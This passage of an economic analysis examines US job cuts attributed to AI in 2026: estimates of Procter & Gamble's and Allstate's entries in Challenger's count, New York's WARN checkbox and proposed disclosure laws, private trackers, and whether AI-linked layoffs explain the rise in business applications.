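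- about 51,000, which is the 49% of P&G's 104,000 employees who work in manufacturing, the basis used by Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*

| Workforce | 20% cut | 25% cut | 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,960 | 10,192 | 12,740 | 15,288 |
| 52,000 | 10,400 | 13,000 | 15,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 16,250 | 19,500 |

The two smaller figures cover only P&G's own employees, but the largest may include contractors. P&G has not given the starting date for its percentages. If it is measuring from an earlier year, it has already made some of the reduction.

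P&G has not said how much of the reduction will come through attrition. A 20% to 30% reduction over four years would require the workforce to shrink by roughly 5% to 9% a year. If that many people resigned or retired each year and P&G replaced none of them, it could reach its target without layoffs. But the people who leave will not always be in the plants and jobs that P&G is automating, so some layoffs are likely. The company can also end contracts with outside firms, which would count toward the target without reducing its own staff.

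### Robots, older automation and AI

P&G wants factories to run for part of the day with nobody on the floor, which it calls "unattended operations". The World Socialist Web Site reported that its Gillette plant in Berlin has run a four-hour night shift unattended and that more than 15 P&G sites now use the approach. The company is also automating much of the work in its distribution network.

| Work | What P&G is automating | Where AI could help |
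|---|---|---|
| Production | Running lines without staff for part of a shift | Spotting faults early and adjusting the line |
| Quality control | Checks on products | Recognizing defects in images |
| Warehouses | Picking products and staging pallets | Helping robots identify and grip items |
| Trucks | Loading, unloading, gate entry and timing of arrivals | Predicting delays |
| Planning | Matching supply to demand | Forecasting what stores will need |

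The last column is partly guesswork because P&G has not broken down the plan by technology. Sensors on its production lines flag quality problems and adjust the machines, according to TIKR's *Procter & Gamble CIO Just Explained How AI and Data Will Drive*, an investor blog's account of remarks by P&G's technology chief. But factories used sensors, conveyor belts and programmed robot arms long before today's AI models existed. A robot that has to pick out a different product each time probably needs AI, while one that always lifts the same box from the same place does not.

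Reynaert told investors that P&G was "using robotics, automation and digitization", and did not mention AI in that sentence. AI features more prominently in the company's long-term aim of an "intelligent, self-orchestrating" supply network that senses demand and balances availability against cost. Human Resources Director reported that P&G named AI among its reasons for the job cuts, but the public record does not show how many of them depend on AI.

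Reynaert said unattended operations could raise productivity by up to 20% by 2030. If a line runs around the clock but needs no staff for four hours, as on the Berlin night shift, the company gets 24 hours of output from 20 hours of staffing, a 20% gain. P&G has not said that it calculated the figure this way. Such a line needs about 17% less labor for the same output, which is less than the low end of the planned reduction.

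The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as the distribution centers. P&G expects automating and integrating its European centers to raise their productivity by 35%. At constant volume, they would then need about 26% less labor, which is well within the planned range. If P&G sells more goods, it will need more labor than these figures imply.

Costs are another motive. P&G expects higher commodity prices to reduce its profit by about $1.4 billion after tax in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, Sellers reported. The company is looking for up to $10 billion in productivity savings over four fiscal years, which its finance chief, Andre Schulten, said it mainly aimed to reinvest in growth. Brian Jacobsen, a strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the $10 billion would be new efficiency and how much would merely offset energy and freight costs. Rising costs give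 P&G a reason to cut jobs, and automation may let it manage with fewer workers. Both explanations can be true, but the Challenger count records only one.

### From a four-year range to one month's number

Challenger had to choose a workforce, a percentage and a geographical scope to enter P&G's plan in its table. Blumenfeld mentions the plan in the firm's November report but gives no number of jobs, so P&G's entry can only be estimated from the surrounding totals.

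Consumer-product companies announced 16,807 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. They had averaged about 3,400 a month from January through October. If the rest of the industry announced cuts at that average rate in November, P&G accounted for around 13,400 of the month's total.

Ohio's total leads to a similar figure. The state had 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 in November 2025. P&G named no locations, so Challenger's usual rule would assign all of its cuts to Ohio, where it has its headquarters. If other Ohio employers announced 1,380 cuts, the statewide total a year earlier, P&G accounts for about 14,400.

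An entry of 13,000 would fit both totals, leaving 3,807 cuts for other consumer-product companies and 2,790 for other Ohio employers. It is 25% (the middle of P&G's range) of 52,000 and 20% (the bottom of the range) of 65,000. Several other numbers in the table of estimates would fit too, but 16,250 and 19,500 are too high if Challenger entered the whole plan under Ohio.

Challenger probably included jobs abroad, though this can't be confirmed. Even at the maximum cut of 30%, P&G would need more than 43,000 product-supply workers in the US to reach 13,000 with American jobs alone. That would be five-sixths of the 52,000 employees it reported across 35 countries, though some of the 43,000 could be American contractors.

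A much smaller, US-only entry would leave many of the cuts unexplained. If half of the 52,000 employees work in the US, even a 30% cut there would be only 7,800 jobs. That month, other consumer-product companies would have had to announce about 9,000 cuts, more than double their industry's monthly average, and other Ohio employers about 8,000. That is possible, but a worldwide figure for P&G is a simpler explanation.

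If Challenger counted P&G's foreign jobs, it probably counted American Express's too, which would make location a weaker explanation for October's low AI total.

The 13,000 cuts would come to about 270 a month if spread evenly over four years, but November's total would include them all. Such a long plan also makes double counting harder to avoid, since P&G may file WARN notices for some of the same jobs in 2028.

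Contractors complicate any later comparison with official data. If P&G ends a contract with a warehouse operator and the operator lays people off, the data count those layoffs under the operator, which may be in another industry. Some workers may instead keep their jobs by moving to another client's warehouse.

Andy Challenger cited P&G as a company tying its cuts to AI, so his firm probably recorded most or all of the plan under AI. An entry of 13,000 would be 62% of November's AI-attributed cuts. Without it, AI would have accounted for 7,992 of 62,321 cuts, or 13% instead of 28%. The 7,992 cuts would still be AI's highest monthly total since July.

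Challenger could also have counted P&G's plan under automation, which it lists separately from AI, based on Reynaert's own words. That would have made the month a record for automation and unremarkable for AI.

### Allstate and the insurance record

Much less is known about Allstate's cuts. *Human Resources Director* reported that the company cited AI as "a factor" in its reductions, but did not say how many jobs were cut or what work they involved. Andy Challenger described the cuts as sizable.

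Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record. Allstate could account for at most that many, assuming Challenger counted it as an insurer. Insurance cuts had averaged about 820 a month from January through October, and cuts in Illinois, Allstate's home state, rose to 7,160 in November from 2,058 a year earlier. Allstate cuts of 4,000 to 5,000 would fit both increases, but so would several smaller announcements. This estimate is less certain than the one for P&G because Illinois is a large state, and many other employers could have raised its total.

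The previous insurance record, 5,459 cuts, was set in November 2008, during the financial crisis. The new total is only 252 higher, so a fairly small number of cuts at Allstate would have been enough to break the record. The industry's total for 2026, 13,921, is more than double the total for the same months of 2025, but nearly two-thirds of it comes from May and November.

Allstate does use AI that could reduce its need for staff. On the company's third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Tom Wilson said that its AI system, ALLIE, now handled "millions of service calls" and that more features were planned for early 2027 (24/7 Wall St., *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls*, 2026). The company is also planning an assistant that can carry out tasks for customers (Hemenway, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, 2026).

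Wilson's figure can be roughly converted into jobs. If a service representative takes 50 calls a day for 220 days a year, that is 11,000 calls, so ALLIE would do the work of about 450 representatives if it fully handled five million calls a year. Calls it passes to a person would save less work. Answering calls could therefore explain hundreds of job cuts but probably not thousands, unless ALLIE handles far more calls or Allstate is also automating other work, such as claims.

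Allstate has made large cuts before without citing AI. During the pandemic it announced 3,800 layoffs, or 7.5% of its workforce, in what it called a restructuring. The cuts were mainly in claims, sales, service and support, according to CBS News' *Allstate To Lay Off 3,800 Employees*. Without a breakdown by type of work, it is hard to tell whether similar cuts in 2026 reflect what AI can now do, ordinary cost-cutting, or both.

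### Has AI spread beyond technology?

Andy Challenger said of November's AI-attributed cuts, "What is different is who is citing it." He pointed to consumer-product makers and insurers that were linking AI and automation to long-term plans. He was right that most of the cuts came from employers outside technology, which accounted for at least two-thirds of them. However, that minimum depends heavily on an entry of 13,000 for P&G. Without it, technology companies, which announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons, could account for all but about 1,000 of the remaining AI-attributed cuts.

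The true number outside technology was probably higher, because Allstate also cited AI and some technology companies must have given other reasons. But the firm does not publish a breakdown of reasons by industry, so outsiders cannot tell how many other insurers or consumer-product companies cited AI. Andy Challenger referred to companies in both industries in the plural, but the coverage of his report names one in each.

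For that reason, International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) goes too far in suggesting that AI-related restructuring is no longer concentrated in technology. A single very large company's plan is weak evidence about its competitors, so counting employers would be a better test than counting jobs. If 20 consumer-product companies had each cited AI for 650 cuts, the total would be the same 13,000, but it would reflect 20 separate decisions.

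Insurers had also cited AI for job cuts before November, which brought a larger number of cuts in the industry. The broker Acrisure did so in May. In July, the travel insurance division of Allianz, a German company, said it would cut up to 1,800 jobs because of its growing use of AI, according to Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026). The same month, Snape (2026) reported in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* that job cuts in the industry were intensifying while the payoff from its spending on technology remained unclear.

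P&G had also started automating well before the announcement. It was running unattended shifts in nine product categories by April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *P&G's Tech Bet Starts Showing Up in Sales*, and in its 2025 annual report the company had already credited automated production lines with helping to improve its supply chain. The November announcement added a public target for reducing the workforce, which Challenger could count. Other manufacturers may be automating just as quickly without announcing a target, so the timing of P&G's announcement doesn't reliably show when AI began to affect factory jobs.

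## New York's layoff notices and other ways of counting AI layoffs

Since March 2025, employers filing notice of a large layoff in New York have had to consider whether technology contributed to it. None of the 162 employers that filed notices in roughly the first year reported that technology had contributed. Yet employers nationwide attributed 54,836 announced job cuts to AI in 2025. Lawmakers in several states and in Congress have since passed or proposed rules that would require more detail.

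### The question on the form

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called the result a minimal change, since the state only added a checkbox to its existing WARN notice form. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs (National Law Review, *New York WARN Act*, 2026). They must then name the technology, and the choices include AI and robotic processes (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025).

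New York's WARN law applies to private employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state. They must give 90 days' notice, compared with 60 under federal law, before closing a site if 25 or more people will lose their jobs. They must also give 90 days' notice before a layoff at one site that affects 250 or more people, or 25 or more if they make up at least a third of the workforce there.

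By early 2026, New York had received more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 employees, and none listed AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* National Law Review reported in May that no employer had attributed layoffs to other kinds of automation either. Employers instead gave reasons such as economic circumstances, bankruptcy, a lost contract or a relocation. If any of the 162 employers had publicly attributed their cuts to AI, they did not do so in their notices.

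On 3 December, Giella (2026) again reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice had cited AI. But she was describing "the year since New York made the change", and that year ended in March. It is therefore well established that no notice cited AI in the first year, but less certain that none has since.

American Express, which linked its October cuts to AI, could be a clearer test. If it lays off 250 or more people at its New York head office, it will have to file a notice and decide whether to tick the box.

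### Why no employer ticked the box

The simplest explanation is that AI caused very few large layoffs in New York. In an August survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, firms in New York and northern New Jersey reported using AI much more than a year earlier, but very few had laid anyone off because of it, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They were more likely to retrain their workers. Some had scaled back hiring because of AI, which layoff notices don't record.

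New York's count of zero could be due to chance. Challenger attributed 4.5% of the cuts announced in 2025 to AI, and the same share of New York's 28,300 workers would be about 1,270 people. But a few large companies account for most AI-attributed cuts, and the state gets its answers from employers, not workers. If 1% of all employers that file notices had reason to tick the box and always did so, the chance of finding none of them among 162 filers would be about 20%. If 3% had reason to tick it, the chance would be below 1%.

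These employers could therefore all have answered honestly, but only if technology contributed to layoffs at no more than about 2% of them. That is hard to believe because the box covers much more than AI. A store that replaced cashiers with self-checkout machines should tick it, as should a warehouse that replaced workers with robots.

The form's wording on technology is broad, but the form can still miss cuts that employers connect with AI. It misses small layoffs, such as Montefiore's cut of 12 nursing jobs in the Bronx. It may also miss companies that cut jobs to pay for data centers, or that remove managers before automating their work. Such a company could reasonably conclude that automation had not contributed to its cuts, even if it told investors that they were about AI.

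Employers also lack guidance on how to answer. Gutstein and Uddin called the checkbox mandatory, but noted that the state had not defined "artificial intelligence" or "robotic process". National Law Review pointed out that legislators never amended the WARN law to include the question, so employers may doubt that they have to answer it. They may also wonder whether to check the box if AI was only one of several reasons for a layoff. Employers that are unsure can leave the box empty, and the state can't tell whether they were unsure or meant "no".

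Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the personnel-services company Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Even employers who understand the box have reasons not to tick it. Doing so brings them no benefit, leads to a second question and may attract attention from unions and reporters. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' potential reluctance as an obstacle when Hochul announced the plan.

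Employers across the country began citing AI openly in the second half of 2025, so a general fear of publicity can't be the whole explanation. The audience probably matters more, because AI is an easier reason to give investors than the people losing their jobs. Some companies may also have exaggerated AI's role to investors and been more accurate on the state's form. The count of zero is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show whether the public statements or the notices are closer to the truth.

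### Bills to get better answers in New York

The form does not appear to have changed in 2026, but state legislators proposed several ways to collect better information. In January, Senator Jeremy Cooney introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would add the question to the WARN law. Employers would have to state whether job losses resulted "in whole or in part" from AI or automation that had replaced or materially altered the workers' duties. They would also have to estimate the percentage of positions affected and describe the technology, as far as they knew.

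This wording would settle whether employers must answer the question and whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoffs. It would still leave out cuts made to free money for AI, since those don't require any change in what the affected workers do. The bill includes a two-year pilot program to check compliance and the accuracy of the data. This is useful because the current form provides no way to tell whether an employer left the answer blank because AI played no part or to avoid disclosing that it did.

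A second proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", would require employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state to give notice of job losses caused wholly or substantially by AI or other automation, according to National Law Review. They would also have to name the supplier of any AI system involved and give affected workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay or retraining. Deliberate violations could cost employers up to $10,000 a day.

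Those duties would help displaced workers but could make the data less accurate. An employer could avoid providing the 90-day transition by attributing layoffs to falling sales instead of automation. The penalties would discourage false answers only if the state could prove that automation had caused the job losses.

The AI Labor Information Act got further. Both houses of the legislature approved it in June, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). It would require annual reports from publicly traded corporations and from businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in New York. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists the information they would have to provide:

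- employees displaced because of AI
- hours reduced because of AI
- jobs created and hours added because of AI
- positions left unfilled because of AI

Unlike WARN notices, these reports would include small layoffs, some jobs lost through attrition, and jobs that AI created. The state would publish totals by industry, region and size of business. But employers would still decide what counted as "because of AI".

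Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, and legislators were still pressing her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Giella did not mention the bill among the state laws she described in December, which suggests it still had not become law.

### New laws in California and Connecticut

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026. It amends the state's WARN law to require additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The amendment does not change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the size of layoff that requires a notice, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by the employment law firm Littler.

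The California law takes effect in July 2027, so it cannot help explain the job cuts of 2026. It will provide a better test than New York's form because the requirement is in the statute and California has so many technology companies. Giella reported that the state's employment department will have to publish quarterly summaries of job losses linked to technology and study how AI affects hiring.

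Connecticut acted sooner with Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026. Under the law, the state uses WARN notices to find out whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. The law also requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in employment decisions.

### The Hawley–Warner bill

On 5 November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which would require national reporting on AI's effects on jobs. All publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which private companies must also report.

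Each employer would report four numbers for its US operations:

- people laid off, if the layoffs were "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their functions
- people hired, if the hiring was substantially due to the employer's adoption of AI
- recently occupied positions that it decided not to fill because AI had replaced or automated their functions
- people it was retraining because of AI

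Suppose the hypothetical insurer from the first section is publicly traded and its software replaces the work of 100 claims handlers. If it lays off 60 and leaves 40 jobs empty as people resign, it would report 60 layoffs and 40 unfilled positions. If it had planned to hire 100 more handlers but bought the software instead, it would report nothing, because nobody had held those jobs.

The test for layoffs is stricter than Challenger's. A company that dismissed people to pay for AI would not have to include them, because AI had not taken over their functions. American Express could also leave out managers it removed before automating their work. A federal total could therefore be far below the Challenger count even if every employer answered honestly.

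The bill would also fix two weaknesses of the Challenger count by excluding foreign jobs and having employers report layoffs each quarter instead of announcing several years of cuts at once. The Labor Department would publish the results and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter and analyze the net effect twice a year.

But the bill has no penalty for late or inaccurate reports. It lets only private companies report confidentially, so publicly traded ones might expect their answers to become public. That could make them as reluctant to report AI layoffs as New York's employers may have been. The bill also doesn't define "substantially," so each company must decide how much of a layoff has to be due to AI.

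The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where it remained in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June with the same reporting requirements (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2026). In December, Giella still described the proposal as pending. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

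Warner has also proposed a voluntary system for collecting data on AI use. Office of Sen. Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026) would let participants give the Labor Department combined data on the tasks people use AI for, where they use it and how that use changes. These data could show that AI was spreading through claims handling, for example, but not whether insurers had cut jobs as a result. Experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) thought it possible that AI changes jobs more often than it eliminates them, in which case the data may still be useful.

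### Private trackers and their different totals

Private trackers don't rely on employers filling in a form, but their totals depend heavily on which companies they include. Duarte's tracker, last updated on 2 October, listed 172,871 workers at 37 companies for 2026, 44% more than the 120,136 cuts Challenger attributed to AI through September.

| Count | Period | Area | Test for including a case | Result |
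|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger count | January–September 2026 | US, possibly with some foreign jobs | AI is the recorded stated reason | 120,136 announced cuts |
| Duarte | January to early October 2026 | Worldwide | Company statements or major media name AI or automation as a driver | 172,871 workers |
| New York form | About a year from March 2025 | Large layoffs in New York | The employer ticks the box | None of nearly 28,300 workers |

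The tracker includes companies based in Europe and India, which probably explains much of the difference between the two private totals. Duarte also counts all 16,000 of Amazon's January 2026 job cuts, more than twice as many as Challenger attributed to AI that month across all employers. Challenger's AI total therefore leaves out at least 8,400 of Amazon's cuts, or about 16% of the difference.

Some entries in the tracker do not meet its own test. The tracker lists ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing computer chips, for cutting 1,700 jobs in January. ASML's finance chief said the company was making changes "at a moment of strength". The entry's only mention of AI is that the AI boom had brought ASML record orders, and nothing in it indicates that AI was replacing workers.

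Like Challenger, the tracker counts the cuts in a multi-year plan in the year the plan is announced, so its claim that companies have "already" cut more than 170,000 roles in 2026 is wrong if any of those plans are unfinished. A few large plans can also make up most of a year's total. Citigroup's target of 20,000 cuts and Dell's 12,500 made up 76% of the total for 2024.

The two private counts differ most on growth. Duarte's tracker counted 150,606 workers for 2025, and its 2026 total was about 15% higher by early October. Challenger's AI total through September was 2.2 times its total for all of 2025. One likely reason is that the tracker's looser test included more of the 2025 cuts that employers explained vaguely, while Challenger filed many of them under other reasons. The tracker covers too few companies to measure the national trend, but its smaller increase is consistent with part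 of Challenger's rise coming from employers becoming more willing to cite AI.

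## The rise in new business filings

Americans filed about 4.7 million business applications in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 15% more than a year earlier, though most applications never lead to a business with employees. Over the same months, employers attributed 120,136 announced job cuts to AI. Those cuts would account for only about a fifth of the increase in applications even if each had led to one, although several commentators argue that people who lose their jobs to AI are starting businesses.

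### From application to employer business

Many people request an employer identification number even though they have no employees, for example to open a business bank account. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* start with requests for these numbers and leave out trusts, estates and some other filings that rarely lead to a business with employees. The bureau then uses applicants' answers to identify those more likely to hire. The table shows each stage, with figures from the bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026).

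| Stage | What qualifies | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business application | A request for a number that remains after the exclusions | 531,423 |
| High-propensity application | Signs that a payroll is fairly likely, such as being a corporation or opening a restaurant | 149,714 |
| Application with planned wages | A date for paying the first wages | 35,695 |
| Employer business within four quarters | A first payroll tax liability within about a year | 29,741 (projected) |
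| Employer business within eight quarters | A first payroll tax liability within about two years | 41,042 (projected) |

If the claims handler from the invented insurer registers a consulting business and works alone, she will probably stay in the first row. If she forms a corporation and pays herself a salary, her company becomes an employer business, with her as its one employee. So the number of employer businesses doesn't show how many founders have hired anyone else.

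Nordqvist (2026) explains in *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* that some owners work alone for years, others drop their plans, and a few hire only after the four-quarter window has closed. Extending the window to two years to include later hiring modestly raises the projected share of June's applicants who become employers, from 5.6% to 7.7%.

The share used to be higher. Since 2005, the Census Bureau has predicted that an average of 10.2% of applications would lead to a business with employees within four quarters, according to the comparison site Finder.

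The bureau makes its projection by estimating each applicant's chance of becoming an employer and adding up the chances. For example, 100 applicants with a 2% chance and ten with a 40% chance add up to six expected employers. Each month's projection covers only businesses that applied that month, so the June 2026 figure excludes a business that applied in 2024 and hired its first worker in June 2026.

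This method could overstate hiring if founders now use AI for work they would once have hired someone to do, because they would be less likely to become employers than earlier applicants who gave similar answers. As of mid-2026, the bureau had complete one-year results only for people who applied by December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The 2026 figures and the 15% rise

Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, down 6.0% from September but above 500,000 for the seventh straight month. Only 34,131 of the applicants, or 6.8%, gave a date for paying wages, Duprey reported. The bureau projected that 27,867 of October's applications would lead to employer businesses within four quarters. Even if all 27,867 came from applicants who gave a date, nearly a fifth of that group would have no payroll a year later.

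July's figures show that business applications and projected employer businesses are only loosely connected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) first put that month's applications at 578,926, about 43,000 more than in June, while projected employer businesses rose by only about 200. The bureau later lowered July's application total to 575,501, still the highest of the year.

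October reports of the 15% rise did not make clear which period it covered. IBTimes UK published the figure three days after the September data came out and paired it with job cuts from January through September, so the rise probably covers the same nine months. The monthly figures support this. Most of the 2025 figures come from FRED's *Business Applications*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database.

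| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March (monthly average) | 424,447 | 505,706 | 19% |
| April | 451,009 | 506,807 | 12% |
| May | 449,117 | 528,929 | 18% |
| June | 459,675 | 535,690 | 17% |
| July | 472,000 | 575,501 | 22% |
| August | 478,074 | about 532,300 | 11% |
| September | 513,819 | 534,947 | 4% |
| October | 498,416 | 501,609 | 1% |

The figures for January through September show a rise of about 16%, but they mix original and revised data. Duprey's revised averages for 2025 and 2026 imply a rise of about 14%. Comparing the 12 months through September with the previous 12 also gives a rise of about 15%, so that could be the period used.

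Most of the growth came before the claim circulated. By September, business applications were only about 4% higher than a year earlier, and in October they were almost level. The year-to-date figure stayed high because the early months of 2025 had been weak.

### Did layoffs cause the rise?

Several publications claim that layoffs drive new filings. BenefitsPRO's *Record layoffs spark a surge in new business formations* (2026), an article for personnel managers, said that people who would once have applied for jobs were registering businesses instead. Garekar's *AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups* (2026) and Tailor Brands' *The State of the American Founder 2026* (2026) cited AI as part of the cause. Tailor Brands sells services to people starting businesses, so it has an interest in the claim.

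Business applications rose while AI-attributed job cuts were still low, though they should have risen after those cuts did if layoffs were responsible. Applications increased by a third between January and September 2025, from 385,555 to 513,819. Challenger had attributed only 75 job cuts to AI by the end of June and 17,375 by the end of September. Applications then reached a record for any three-month period, 1.56 million from November 2025 through January 2026, according to CNBC figures cited by the magazine SUCCESS. Employers attributed only about 14,000 cuts to AI in those three months.

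The best evidence for a link comes from 2026. AI-attributed job cuts peaked in May and business applications peaked in July, which would make sense if people took about two months to file. Monthly AI-attributed cuts from January through August have a correlation of 0.93 with applications two months later, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

But that result depends on only eight pairs of months and on a delay chosen because it fits. Without the delay, the correlation from January through October is close to zero. Adding the last four months of 2025 to the delayed comparison lowers its correlation to about 0.55, partly because applications fell in December 2025, two months after a jump in AI-attributed cuts. The effect is also implausibly large. In the eight pairs, each additional AI-attributed cut goes with about two additional applications, so each laid-off worker would have had to register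 about two businesses.

Layoffs for other reasons don't explain the increase either. They probably lead to many applications every year, since they far outnumber AI-attributed cuts, but there is little sign that they have risen. Announced cuts fell by nearly 40% in the first nine months of 2026, and new unemployment claims were unusually low in late September.

#### Industries and regions

Technology companies accounted for most of the AI-attributed cuts in spring. Many of the people they laid off would probably start businesses in the information industry (which includes software publishing) or in professional services (which includes consulting and custom programming). The table compares the June figures with those in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), from which the January figures can also be calculated.

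| Industry of the new business | January | February | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | about 109,400 | 76,926 | 97,096 |
| Professional services | about 71,400 | 74,748 | 82,990 |
| Construction | about 46,300 | 47,959 | 48,933 |
| Finance and insurance | about 19,400 | 19,974 | 19,512 |
| Information | about 10,800 | 10,974 | 12,999 |
| All industries | 526,882 | 496,443 | 531,423 |

Which industries contributed most to the rise in applications depends on the starting month. From February to June, retail accounted for 58% of the increase, while professional services and information together accounted for 29%. But retail applications had just fallen 30% in a month, so measuring from February makes their growth look unusually strong. Measured from January, retail applications fell, while applications rose 16% in professional services and 20% in information.

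The growth in professional services and information is consistent with laid-off technology workers starting businesses, but also with AI making such businesses cheaper to start. The layoff explanation fits finance less well. Financial technology companies and insurers announced nearly 9,000 job cuts in May, yet applications in finance and insurance were no higher in June than in February. Some of those workers may have started consulting firms, which would count under professional services.

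Regional data offer little support for the layoff explanation. Announced job cuts surged in Texas in April and in California in May. But from February to June, applications rose 8.5% in both the West, which includes California, and the Midwest. They rose about 6% in both the Northeast and the South, which includes Texas. In June, the month after California's surge in cuts, applications grew faster in the Midwest than in the West. Regions are large enough to hide a local effect, so comparing individual cities would provide stronger evidence.

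*When the Job Market Tightens, Startups Surge*, by an *Entrepreneur* contributor (Cavanah, 2026), named Montana and Wyoming as states with record growth in new businesses. Neither state was a center of the job cuts attributed to AI. Cavanah also refers to more than 5.9 million businesses "formed", but that number makes sense only as a count of applications.

#### How many applications laid-off workers could account for

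There were about 590,000 to 640,000 more business applications in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, depending on which data revisions are included. The table uses the midpoint, 615,000, and is based on the assumption that one American worker lost a job for each of the 120,136 cuts attributed to AI.

| Share of those workers who apply | Applications | Share of the rise |
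|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,007 | 1% |
| 10% | 12,014 | 2% |
| 25% | 30,034 | 5% |
| 100% | 120,136 | 20% |

Even these percentages are probably too high. Some of the cuts were to vacant jobs or jobs abroad, and others had not yet happened. Some of the people laid off would also have started businesses anyway. AI-attributed cuts probably account directly for a few percent of the rise at most.

Tailor Brands' own figures for March make the same point. The company set 15,341 AI-attributed cuts beside 580,612 applications and wrote that the two numbers "explain almost everything happening in the American economy". The cuts equal 2.6% of the applications. (The Census Bureau's total for March was 491,941. The higher figure probably lacks the usual adjustment for the time of year.)

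### A boom that began in 2020

Business applications had been high for years before employers began citing AI for large numbers of job cuts. Americans filed an average of 292,344 a month in 2018 and 2019, Duprey reported. The average was about 451,000 in 2021 and about 523,000 in the first ten months of 2026. More than two-thirds of the increase from the 2018–2019 average had therefore occurred by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

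*America's Enterprising Spirit Is Booming After Decades-Long Slump* (Ember, 2026) attributed the start of the boom in new businesses to effects of the pandemic, including mass layoffs and remote work. Layoffs can therefore contribute to such a boom. But the pandemic put millions of people out of work within weeks, far more than the AI-attributed cuts of 2026 could have.

Growth since then has been uneven, as the annual totals show:

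- 5.41 million in 2021
- 5.08 million in 2022
- 5.48 million in 2023
- 5.21 million in 2024
- 5.62 million in 2025, later revised to about 5.7 million

In 2024, the second full year after ChatGPT's release, Americans filed fewer business applications than in 2021, so cheap AI tools alone were evidently not enough to keep applications rising. The tools may have had more influence from 2025, when they were better and more people knew how to use them, but that influence can't be distinguished from other changes in the annual totals.

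O'Trakoun (2026), in *Application Accepted*, cites earlier research by Chen Yeh, a colleague at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which found that the pandemic surge in business applications contributed to openings of new workplaces and to job creation. When Yeh wrote in January 2025, the surge seemed to be ending. Applications then rose again, but fewer of the new applicants planned to pay wages.

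### AI makes some businesses cheaper to start

Duprey considers AI the most likely reason that Americans are starting so many businesses without employees. A founder might once have paid a developer to build a website, a freelancer to write the text and a part-timer to do the bookkeeping. AI can now draft much of this work for a monthly subscription, so people can test an idea before spending much on it.

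The trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar argument in a July research note. It found that business applications had risen 24% since ChatGPT's release and had grown fastest in the industries most exposed to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). The firm argued that AI lets a small team handle accounting, marketing and customer service until it earns enough to hire specialists, so some businesses that would once have been too small to cover their costs can survive.

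The comparison between industries is better evidence than the 24% increase. International Business Times' *AI Revolution Helps Fuel Surge In US Small Business Formation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that filings in professional services had grown four times as fast as those in construction since ChatGPT's release. If people were starting businesses only because they felt less secure, there would be no obvious reason for filings to grow fastest in AI-exposed industries. Annual applications rose only 11% from 2022 to 2025, so the 24% figure must depend on the starting month or include growth in 2026.

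Those industries differ in startup costs as well as in their exposure to AI. A consultant can start at home with a laptop, while a builder needs equipment and often a loan, so higher interest rates may have held construction back. Finance also complicates the argument, because AI can do many of its tasks, yet applications in finance and insurance hardly changed between January and June 2026.

Citadel also noted that the median seed-stage startup, a young company at an early stage of raising money, shrank from five employees to four in the first quarter of 2023. That was one quarter after ChatGPT's release, too soon for many companies to have reorganized around it. Citadel pointed out that interest rates were rising and demand for workers was weakening at the time.

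#### More founders, fewer planned payrolls

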